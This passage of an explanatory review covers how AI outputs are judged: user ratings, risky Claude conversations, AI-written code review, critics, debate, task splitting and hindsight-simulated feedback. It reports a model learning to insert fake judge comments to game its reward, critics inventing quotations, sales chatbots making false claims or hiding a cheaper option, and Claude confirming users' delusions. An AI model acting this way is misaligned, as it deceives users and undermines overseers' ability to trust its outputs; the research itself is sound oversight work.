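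OpenAI does mention measuring whether users return each day, week or month. A return visit reflects more experience than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down given right after a reply. But like time spent, returning can be a sign of dependence, and someone whose problem is solved may have no reason to come back. OpenAI notes that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked.

### Faults that develop over a long conversation

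In August 2025, OpenAI reported that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. A judge who saw only the early reply would be right to approve it but would miss the later failure.

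More messages also give a model more chances to fail. If a safeguard fails on one message in 1,000 and never gets worse, the chance of at least one failure is 1% over 10 messages and 26% over 300. To find out whether the safeguard itself gets worse, a developer has to compare the failure rate per message early and late in conversations.

OpenAI has described warning signs that become clear only over a long conversation or across several, so sometimes no single message looks dangerous. It now gives ChatGPT summaries of relevant safety context. OpenAI reported that, with these summaries, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. If these are relative gains, they don't show how often the model still fails, because a rise from 10% to about 15% and one from 50% to 76% would both count as 52%.

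In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. OpenAI wanted this result, because it suggests that the summaries don't make ordinary replies worse. But a developer who relied on votes from these chats would have seen no reason to add the summaries.

OpenAI has worked with clinicians on how ChatGPT responds to distress and emotional reliance, and has added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods had revealed unwanted behaviour that existing tests missed. It has since added reviews of whole sequences of actions.

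### Ratings of risky conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, language models read and classified the conversations and summarized groups of similar ones.

The researchers looked for three risks. A conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance if Claude confirmed a delusion. The user could hand moral judgements over to Claude, such as whether a partner was a bad person. Or the user could hand over personal decisions and actions, such as what to write in a message ending a relationship. Each risk could be absent, mild, moderate or severe.

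Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

These figures are shares of conversations, and the share of people affected could be very different. If severe risks of false beliefs were spread evenly, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have a 32% chance of at least one such conversation. The risks are more likely to be concentrated among certain users, but the researchers couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

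Claude seldom invented false information outright. More often, it confirmed what a user already suspected, and the user built on that. In some conversations, it treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were spying on the user. Most conversations with a moderate or severe risk of false beliefs escalated this way, while those about moral judgements more often stayed at the same level.

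To study ratings, the researchers used a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They compared the share of thumbs up in the whole sample with the share in risky conversations and the share in conversations with signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written.

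| What could go wrong | Ratings when the risk was moderate or severe | Ratings when there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| The user adopts false beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| The user relies on Claude's moral judgements | Above average | Below average |
| The user relies on Claude's decisions or words | Above average | Below average |

The low ratings in the last column are encouraging. They suggest that users mark a conversation down when they recognise the harm in time. But the researchers often identified these cases by the users' expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice would naturally rate it poorly. The result also doesn't show that users recognise most harm. Most users who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them, and their ratings stayed high.

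Some of the risky conversations may also have done no harm. A person who asks for a complete draft of a difficult message may get one that expresses their views well, and Sharma and colleagues accept that people can have good reasons to defer to an adviser. The AI classifier was also imprecise. It came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. It could rate a conversation as moderate, and therefore risky, when people considered it mild.

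Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model had learned the users' apparent preference. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit risky replies, for example by asking the model to confirm a claim or tell the user what to do. They generated 32 replies to each prompt with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and chose among them using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the share of chosen replies that were risky.

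This is evidence against the idea that training on human judgements must push a model towards such replies. It is also disappointing, because one might hope that a reward model meant to favour honesty and harmlessness would steer away from them. The researchers' grader sometimes classified similar replies differently, so it could have missed a small effect. The test also used invented prompts and one company's reward model. A developer who added raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to such a model's scores, as OpenAI did with its main reward signal, could still push a model towards these replies even if the original scores did not.

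### Who rates, and compared with what

Most users never rate a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied after both ordinary and emotional conversations, and 5% of satisfied users give a thumbs up. After ordinary conversations, 10% of dissatisfied users give a thumbs down, but after emotional ones only 5% do, because more of them want to leave without rating. Thumbs up would then make up 54% of ratings for ordinary conversations and 70% for emotional ones, although users were equally satisfied with both. Sharma and colleagues found similar rating patterns in every subject area, so differences between subjects don't explain their result. But within a subject, users who seek reassurance may still differ from others in when they choose to rate.

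The same problem affects trends. In the rated conversations, moderate and severe risks became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase continued over several months, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any one cause. Better models may have given users fewer ordinary failures to complain about. If 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and better models remove 300 complaints about other things, the risky share rises from 5% to about 7%, even though there are still 50 risky conversations.

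Even a complete set of ratings wouldn't show how the same users would have rated a different reply. Someone who already trusts Claude completely might also have given a thumbs up to a reply that challenged them. Each rating also applies to a whole conversation, so a user may approve of the friendly start but not the bad advice that followed. Cheng and colleagues' randomised trials did compare ratings of different replies, and their results make it more likely that the high ratings of risky conversations at least partly reflect a real preference.

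### Votes on public leaderboards

Each vote on ChatbotArena compares two replies, which removes one difficulty of interpreting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the visitors and their prompts aren't necessarily representative, and visitors still vote before they have had time to act on a reply.

A leaderboard built on such votes can also mislead if developers choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Chatbot Arena for letting some large developers privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. On the usual scale, a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of votes. This is a small lead, but it could change the order of closely matched models.

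New votes on the released version would remove this error. Releasing the version people like best is also not dishonest, provided the public score comes from new votes. But if the versions really differ, choosing among them by votes is a form of best-of-n sampling, applied to whole models instead of single replies. New votes won't correct for a preference for flattery if the new voters share it.

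### Code after approval

Software companies keep records of what happens to a code change after someone approves it. A developer usually submits the change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before one of them merges it into the shared code. If the change causes trouble, someone can later revert it. Each merge is therefore a judgement of a single output, which researchers can compare with later events such as a revert.

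*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

| Measure | Before the target | By the end |
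|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. AI use probably didn't cause all of this, since developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them. The main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is an increase to 1.46 times. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

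He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. That is fair next to the doubling of output, but the share of pull requests that developers didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. Even an unchanged merge rate would mean something different by the end, because humans checked less of the code before merging it. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 later. The number that received written comments from a human rose from about 39 to 65, while the number without any rose from about 61 to 245.

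Events after merging are better evidence of quality. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI-written pull requests were as likely as others to receive a human review, and they attracted about 9% more comments once the researchers adjusted for size. These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely.

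The company's records of reverts and fixes don't rule out a slower decline, because they don't cover failures in service or how easy the code is to maintain. Somebody has to discover a fault before reverting the change, and code that works today can be hard to modify next year. The study also took place under favourable conditions, at a company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. In the company's older code, the gain from adopting AI was only about 12% and could have been due to chance.

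A merged pull request is much stronger evidence that someone checked the code in some projects than in others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that another person reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific AI users may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI in open-source projects had no review or comment from anyone else. The studies probably cover very different projects, so before treating a merge as approval, a researcher has to find out whether anyone in those projects looked at the code.

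### From more code to useful software

Even if every merged change is good, together they may not produce software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because developers from the same period might be using AI privately.

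With all the AI tools in the study, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They recorded 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (packaged versions of their software). A company that counted lines or commits would greatly overestimate the increase in finished software.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, where C is the amount of code, H is human effort and both start at 1,

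output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because people can't process the code any faster. On this explanation, releases can be missing even when the code is good, because a change can wait a long time for someone to review it or finish the rest of the product.

The researchers also examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, another software site. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, though hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, which the researchers estimated from ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of the four. A larger share of the new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

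Many of the extra apps may be poor, or good ones may take longer than three months to find users. People also have limited time for apps, so better apps could replace worse ones without increasing total use. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations because downloads alone don't show whether people who tried the new apps kept using them or what they had used before. The study also doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use.

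## Experiments that help the judge check more

When AI helped developers at one software company write far more code, the share of changes that received written comments from a human reviewer fell by nearly half. A developer who can't add more reviewing can try to make each review more effective. A second model can criticise the output, the judge can take the task in smaller parts, two models can argue in front of the judge, or a computer can do some of the checking. These methods all help the judge examine an output before anyone uses it, but none of them by itself shows what will happen afterwards. For example, a critic might confirm every fact in a reply that takes the user's side in a quarrel, and the reply could still make the user less willing to apologise.

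### Critiques from another model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. The stronger model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle, then argued for its answer. In the baseline, the judge saw only the answer and this defence. In the main test, the stronger model also played a critic and said whether it agreed with the answer and why.

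The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything does badly. In three of five pairs of models, the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points, though one of those gains was only 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The judges' false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points. Letting the author and critic answer each other changed no more than about 6% of verdicts, so a single critique gave nearly all of the benefit and took less computation.

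In the other two pairs, the critic made no clear difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it made the judge less careful. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. When it didn't, it mostly repeated the critic's claims. A developer can test for both problems in advance, although five pairs are too few to show that they always determine whether a critic helps.

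Critics can also invent faults. Elasky et al. cite Saunders et al. (2022) and McAleese et al. (2024), in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes described problems that didn't exist. Suppose 200 of 1,000 programs are wrong, and a critic finds the fault in 70% of them but invents one in 20% of the correct ones. It raises 140 real objections and 160 false ones, so a judge who believed them all would reject more good programs than bad. The judge still has to check each objection, which is quick if the critic gives an input that makes the program fail and slow if it only calls the design fragile.

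In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about his work at OpenAI, Leike (2024) describes how the company trained a critic of this kind. People inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded them, and OpenAI used RLHF to train a model to point out such flaws. The trained critic missed far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT did. OpenAI then had people judge programs whose bugs came from the model that wrote them, without letting them run the code. People with the critic's help did better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. The critic had trained on planted bugs like those in the first test, so the second test, though inconclusive, is the better guide to its value.

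### Showing evidence or giving a verdict

In two of Elasky and colleagues' pairs, the judge deferred to the critic, and something similar happens with people. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for an average person. But people did better on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident.

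The researchers gave people different parts of the fact-checker's work on these 280 sentences. Without help, people were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and quotations from web pages raised this to 73.3%, the only clear improvement among nine kinds of help. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but did worse than people without help when it was wrong. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

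A developer can therefore accept the AI's verdict where the AI is confident and take a majority vote of people with quotations elsewhere. This combination was right on 91.3% of all the sentences. But when the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and a display that included the AI's verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were alone.

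*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect on a wider range of tasks, such as recognising unsafe plans, lies and bias. Its 416 raters answered 3,957 questions, and the researchers took the most common answer from three raters. Some raters saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. Others saw a version of the task that Gemini had split into parts.

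| Help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Task split into parts | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. Without help, people and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of the questions. When people saw Sonnet's three answers, this rose to about 28%. Those lost corrections are what a developer wants from people who serve as a second check on a model. The comparison was observational, so Shi and colleagues don't claim that the help caused the change, but Jain and colleagues' results make that explanation plausible.

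The researchers offered alternatives to prevent this, hiding which answer the model preferred and shuffling the order. But when the model's preferred answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people rarely picked the right one. On a set of questions about lying models, they did so 11% of the time.

### Breaking a task into parts

Splitting a task should help because a person can often judge a small part of something too large to judge as a whole. In Shi and colleagues' version, the model states the goal, divides the task, answers the parts where its confidence is high and leaves the rest to the person. It then combines the answers into a final response for the person to review.

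On questions about different cultures, the model had already answered 96% of the parts, so in practice people mostly reviewed its work instead of contributing their own. In one set of detailed plans for an AI agent, people recognised 84.9% of the unsafe plans with the split task, down from 89.7% without help.

The best-known early example is OpenAI's work on summarising books (Wu and colleagues, 2021). The model summarises short passages, then summarises groups of those summaries, until one summary covers the whole book. Someone who hasn't read the book can check each summary against the summaries it was made from, in a fraction of the time it would take to read the book.

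Errors pass upward in such a scheme. If the summary of one passage leaves out a murder, a judge who compares the chapter summary with the passage summaries will find nothing missing. If an important event has a 90% chance of surviving each of three steps, it has a 73% chance of reaching the final summary, although the judge at each step sees a loss of only 10%. Checking the final summary directly against the book for a few important events would reveal the larger loss.

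The split can also be wrong. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), on models that delegate work to copies of themselves, points out that a reward for solving subtasks doesn't show that they were the right ones to create. An agent asked why a company's profits fell could correctly answer ten questions about its costs and never look at its sales. The paper's method trains the model to write criteria for judging its own work, but doesn't use the reward for solving the task in that training. Otherwise, the model could learn to write generous criteria along with answers that meet them, and its scores would rise without its work improving.

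Some parts of a split task remain as hard to judge as the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether an AI agent is scheming (secretly working against its developer). One part of that task is deciding how relevant a particular experiment is. This takes expert judgement, and a mistake can invalidate the conclusion. Splitting is still useful if each part is easier than the original task.

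The same paper warns against treating the parts as independent. Suppose four experiments each have a 20% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all four miss it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If all four rely on the same faulty assumption, the chance could be as high as 20%. In that case, a judge who approved each experiment separately and multiplied the risks would be far too confident.

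### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker model decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to follow an argument about the weakest points instead of searching the whole answer for them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a mistaken belief about the subject, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, one model argued for a single answer, right or wrong, and people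 could question the model. That group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is encouraging but smaller than it looks, because guessing alone would have been right half the time. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would put a margin of error of about 10 points around the final 57.6%. Debate may have made people doubt their mistaken beliefs without reliably leading them to the truth. Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

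Earlier experiments also disagreed, partly because their judges had different information. As Elasky and colleagues recount, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Such debaters give the judge new evidence by quoting the passage. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weaker benefits, or none, when the judge could see everything. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers could look things up themselves, and showing them an AI's case for each side didn't improve their accuracy.

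Debate works only if the truth is easier to argue for. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some evidence that it is, since models argued best for what they believed. But a model that shares a common misconception would presumably argue well for that too. Style can also sway judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that devices such as jargon and extra length moved 369 human judges 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

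### Training an author against a critic

The experiments so far used models that were already trained, so none learned to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human judge. They used mathematics problems with known answers but hid the answers from the judge, a smaller model that did not change during training.

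In the baseline, the model being trained wrote a solution and the judge assessed whether the final answer was right. The model soon learned to add comments written as if they came from the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as it checked less and less, and accuracy fell while reward kept rising.

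In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions. If a share r of the judge's votes approved a solution, its author received a reward of r and its critic received 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when a computer checked answers against known ones, so adding critics achieved about 45% of the gain from using known answers. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

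The critic then became the main threat to the judge's accuracy. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge found length convincing. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle mistake. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions didn't work, because it was rewarded for winning and learned to quibble anyway. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solution's author reply helped in that case, which suggests that replies can be valuable in training even though they made little difference to Elasky and colleagues' finished models.

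Kenton and colleagues also showed the judge two solutions at once, as in ordinary votes, without a critic. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than it did the judge that saw a single solution.

Another option is to train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Leike describes an OpenAI experiment on school mathematics with three models. One tried to solve each problem correctly, another tried to pass off a wrong solution as right, and a small model learned to tell the difference. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution judged the answers more accurately and more quickly. Ordinary training on correctness made their judgements worse. However, the model trained to write easily checked solutions solved fewer problems than it could have with ordinary training.

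### Tests, answer keys and proofs

The 77.3% that Kenton and colleagues reached with known answers shows why developers prefer automatic checks where they can get them. But somebody has to write the tests, and the tests can be wrong. Elasky and colleagues' debates exposed cases in BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where the tests didn't match the instructions. If the instructions allow a list in any order but the test accepts only alphabetical order, training will penalize correct programs. Training can also reward a program that fails on every negative number if no test includes one.

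Answer keys for professional work are harder still to get right. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic system that writes questions in finance, law and other fields from public documents. One AI agent works out an answer from quoted evidence. A second agent has to reach the same answer from the same evidence, without seeing the first agent's answer. A third compares the two answers and goes back to the documents, in case both agents relied on the same false assumption.

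At least 76.7% of the questions that passed needed a repair first. The usual problem was a mismatch between the question and the marking scheme, which might require something the question hadn't asked for or reject an equivalent answer. After the repairs, people with finance backgrounds still found substantive problems in 12 of 186 questions, or about 6%.

A small share of faulty questions matters more as models improve. Suppose the answer key marks right answers wrong on 6 of 100 questions. Those 6 questions account for at most 15% of the failures of a model that fails 40 questions, but they could account for 60% of the failures of a model that fails 10. In that case, a developer who trained the better model on its failures would mostly teach it to give wrong answers.

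A formal proof is the strictest check available. Its author writes each step in a language that a computer can verify, so a confident tone can't hide a gap. Verification settles whether the theorem follows as stated, but not whether the statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a program sorts lists and states the theorem as "the output is always in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The theorem must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, and a proof checker can't detect that this condition is missing. A person still has to read the statement, though a few lines are much easier to check than a long proof.

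### Whether checking stays easier than producing

Leike argues for this work on the grounds that evaluating something is generally easier than producing it, and that an AI assistant makes evaluation easier still. The assistant's help is also easier to evaluate than the original output, so the process can repeat. He hopes to use this process to supervise an AI that does AI safety research.

Elasky and colleagues' results support the first step. Their models solved 60% to 74% of the problems as authors and judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly as critics. A critic that approved every solution would be right about 60% to 74% of the time, and all the models did better than that. But the advantage was present in all five pairs, including the two where the critic didn't help, so it isn't enough for a model to check better than it produces, and the judge must also gain something from the checking.

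Kenton and colleagues ran into the same problem. A critic that learned from the true answers became good at recognising wrong solutions, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. The judge needs to understand an objection, which may not be possible if it depends on unfamiliar mathematics.

It can also be hard to know which requirements to check, even when checking each one is easy. A bank manager in 2007 could easily have confirmed that a portfolio of mortgage securities offered high interest and had a good record. To reject it, he would have had to understand a danger that most bankers had overlooked, which might take more knowledge than assembling the portfolio did.

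The evidence is mixed on whether supervision can keep up as models grow stronger. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models write better critiques but also produce work that is harder to criticise. Engels and colleagues (2025), cited by Elasky and colleagues, compared several methods of supervision and found that all of them failed more often as the supervised system grew stronger. Leike reports that large models trained on a smaller model's labels often outperformed the smaller model on language tasks, but hardly did so when predicting which reply people would prefer. He took this as some evidence that ordinary RLHF won't keep working as models overtake their judges.

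*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that a weaker model's critiques could help a stronger model. The stronger model solved 43 of 60 competition mathematics problems (71.7%) alone and 45 (75%) with critiques from a model that solved 40%. A gain of two problems could be luck. Nearly all tests of these methods also use questions with known answers, because researchers couldn't otherwise measure success, and such questions are probably among the easiest to check.

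### Whether this work mainly makes AI more capable

In *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, AI researcher David Krueger objects to the goal of helping judges check more. Researchers often justify AI-assisted judgement by imagining an AI that runs a company and makes decisions no person could assess alone. Krueger thinks nobody should build such a system. He would rather make AI reliable at simpler tasks that people can judge without AI help, and build agreement not to attempt more. From that point of view, helping judges supervise harder tasks mostly helps developers build more capable systems.

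One reply to the post argues that the danger comes from a model's intelligence, whatever its job. If developers keep building smarter models but can train them only on observable results, the models will learn to manipulate those results. By this argument, anyone worried about the danger should ask developers to stop building larger models instead of discouraging research on supervising them. Krueger answered that the two requests are compatible and that how developers train a model also matters.

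Another commenter sided with Krueger, arguing that companies will want better supervision as soon as it becomes practical because it improves their products, so safety researchers should work on problems that companies would neglect. A third pointed out that making AI reliable at simple tasks also advances capability, since it requires models that learn more from each human judgement.

The experiments partly support Krueger, because their successes are mostly higher scores in mathematics and programming. But Kenton and colleagues' critic also stopped the model from impersonating its judge, which a developer would want even if accuracy hadn't improved.

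Krueger later added that his main concern was circularity. If a developer trusts a system because an AI assistant approved it, someone must first have shown that the assistant is safe. Debate is supposed to avoid this by rewarding the critic for finding faults, so the judge doesn't have to trust the critic. Kenton and colleagues tested this by instructing the author model to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, with or without a critic. They call this a fairly mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

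Krueger sees one use for AI-assisted judgement, as an additional safety filter. A developer would release a system only if people approved it both with AI help and without. Shi and colleagues' results suggest keeping the unaided judges, who corrected well over a third of the model's mistakes, while judges with AI help corrected about a fifth. Requiring both approvals would keep the unaided judges' objections and add any that the AI helped people find, but it would also block more good systems.

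## Experiments that judge longer stretches or later results

A developer can change what judges rate instead of helping them examine an output. Judges can rate a whole conversation, or rate advice after seeing what happened to someone who took it. Rating this way rewards a model for effects that the judge of a single reply has to guess. But it also rewards a model for producing good-looking results by any means it can find, and researchers disagree about whether this kind of rating makes models safer.

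### Showing the judge a simulated outcome

Real outcomes can take months to appear, and bad advice would harm users in the meantime. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated the outcomes in *RLHS*. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated user acts on the chatbot's advice and a model predicts what follows before a judge gives an opinion.

They distinguish two ways to value a conversation. Its foresight value is how well the judge expects things to turn out for the user, given everything the chatbot has said. Its hindsight value is how well things turn out on average according to a separate model of the world, which predicts the results of the user's decision without reading the conversation. Both values are discounted returns.

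Suppose a laptop has a 30% chance of suiting a customer. A suitable laptop is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If a chatbot tells her the true odds, she buys nothing, and the foresight value is 0. If the chatbot praises the laptop until she is 90% sure it will suit her, she buys it, and the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Her actual expected value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Ordinary RLHF would reward the false praise, while a simulation with the true odds would penalise it.

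The simulation can be somewhat wrong and still have this effect. If it estimates the chance at 40%, the false praise still scores −0.2. The chatbot's claims change what the customer expects but not what the simulated laptop does, so raising false hopes doesn't by itself improve the score.

But a larger error can bring the problem back. If the simulation puts the chance at 60%, every sale scores 0.2 on average, and false praise is one way to make a sale. The chatbot can't cause the error, but training can still teach it to recommend whatever the simulation overrates.

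Liang and colleagues also prove that votes with hindsight approach those of a judge who sees every consequence, provided the hindsight reaches far enough. If the judge sees N steps of the future, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit falls from 9 without hindsight to about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. With γ = 0.99, it is still about 60 after 50 steps. Hindsight therefore has to reach much further when distant results matter more, and long simulations are harder to get right.

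### Chatbots that give buying advice

The researchers tested the method on three tasks, in which a chatbot helped a customer choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. The customer had three options and one thing they required, such as 8K resolution in a television. Only the chatbot could see a table of the options' features. The table left some features unspecified, so the chatbot could claim that an option had them.

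True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. If two televisions had 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scored 1 and buying the second scored 0.77.

A 70-billion-parameter model played the customers and judges. In the RLHF version, it compared two shops' chatbot conversations before it was given any information about the purchases. In the main RLHS version, it compared them after being told whether each purchase met the requirement. The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter shopping chatbot.

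| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with the large model predicting outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the chatbot's own model predicting outcomes | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The first chatbot's customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but at least 71% of them must have bought something unsuitable, because no other outcome scores below zero. The last row supports the claim that a rough simulation can be good enough. But a utility of 0.18 is only modestly better than selling nothing, though some customers had no suitable option to buy.

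The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern. Training an eight-billion-parameter model only on shopping conversations also changed how truthful it was on other tasks. Its average accuracy on a set of hallucination tests was 44% before training, 43% after RLHF and 50% after RLHS.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of the eight-billion-parameter chatbot. Each person chose questions from a short menu and read replies that the chatbot had generated in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

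| Measure | RLHF chatbot | RLHS chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings hardly differ. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random RLHF customer would give a higher immediate rating than a random RLHS customer about 51% of the time. In hindsight, the RLHS customer would give the higher rating about 71% of the time. The researchers also found no significant correlation between the RLHF chatbot's immediate ratings and true utility, so a higher immediate rating didn't reliably mean that the chatbot had served the customer better.

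This is the clearest experimental case for hindsight, but the conditions were favourable. The models were small, each buyer had a single absolute requirement, and the simulation only involved looking up a feature in a table. Predicting the results of career advice would be far harder.

People also gave none of the training feedback. To check their simulated judge, the researchers had 30 people compare the two shops in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the judge every time. With only ten scenarios, the judge could still disagree with the majority in up to about 26% of cases.

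A judge with hindsight can also miss a harm if the feedback covers only part of the outcome. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The RLHS chatbot said that the only suitable one cost $950, although another cost $770. The customer bought the $950 model, and the true utility was 0.81. The judge learned only that the dishwasher met the requirement, not that the customer had overpaid. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices. They also tested a version in which the judge received all the information, which a developer could provide in a simulated shop but seldom in real life.

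### Judging the whole conversation

A judge who reads a whole conversation can see some results of its early replies, which gives limited hindsight without a simulation. In 2024, Shani and colleagues applied reinforcement learning from human preferences to multi-turn conversations.

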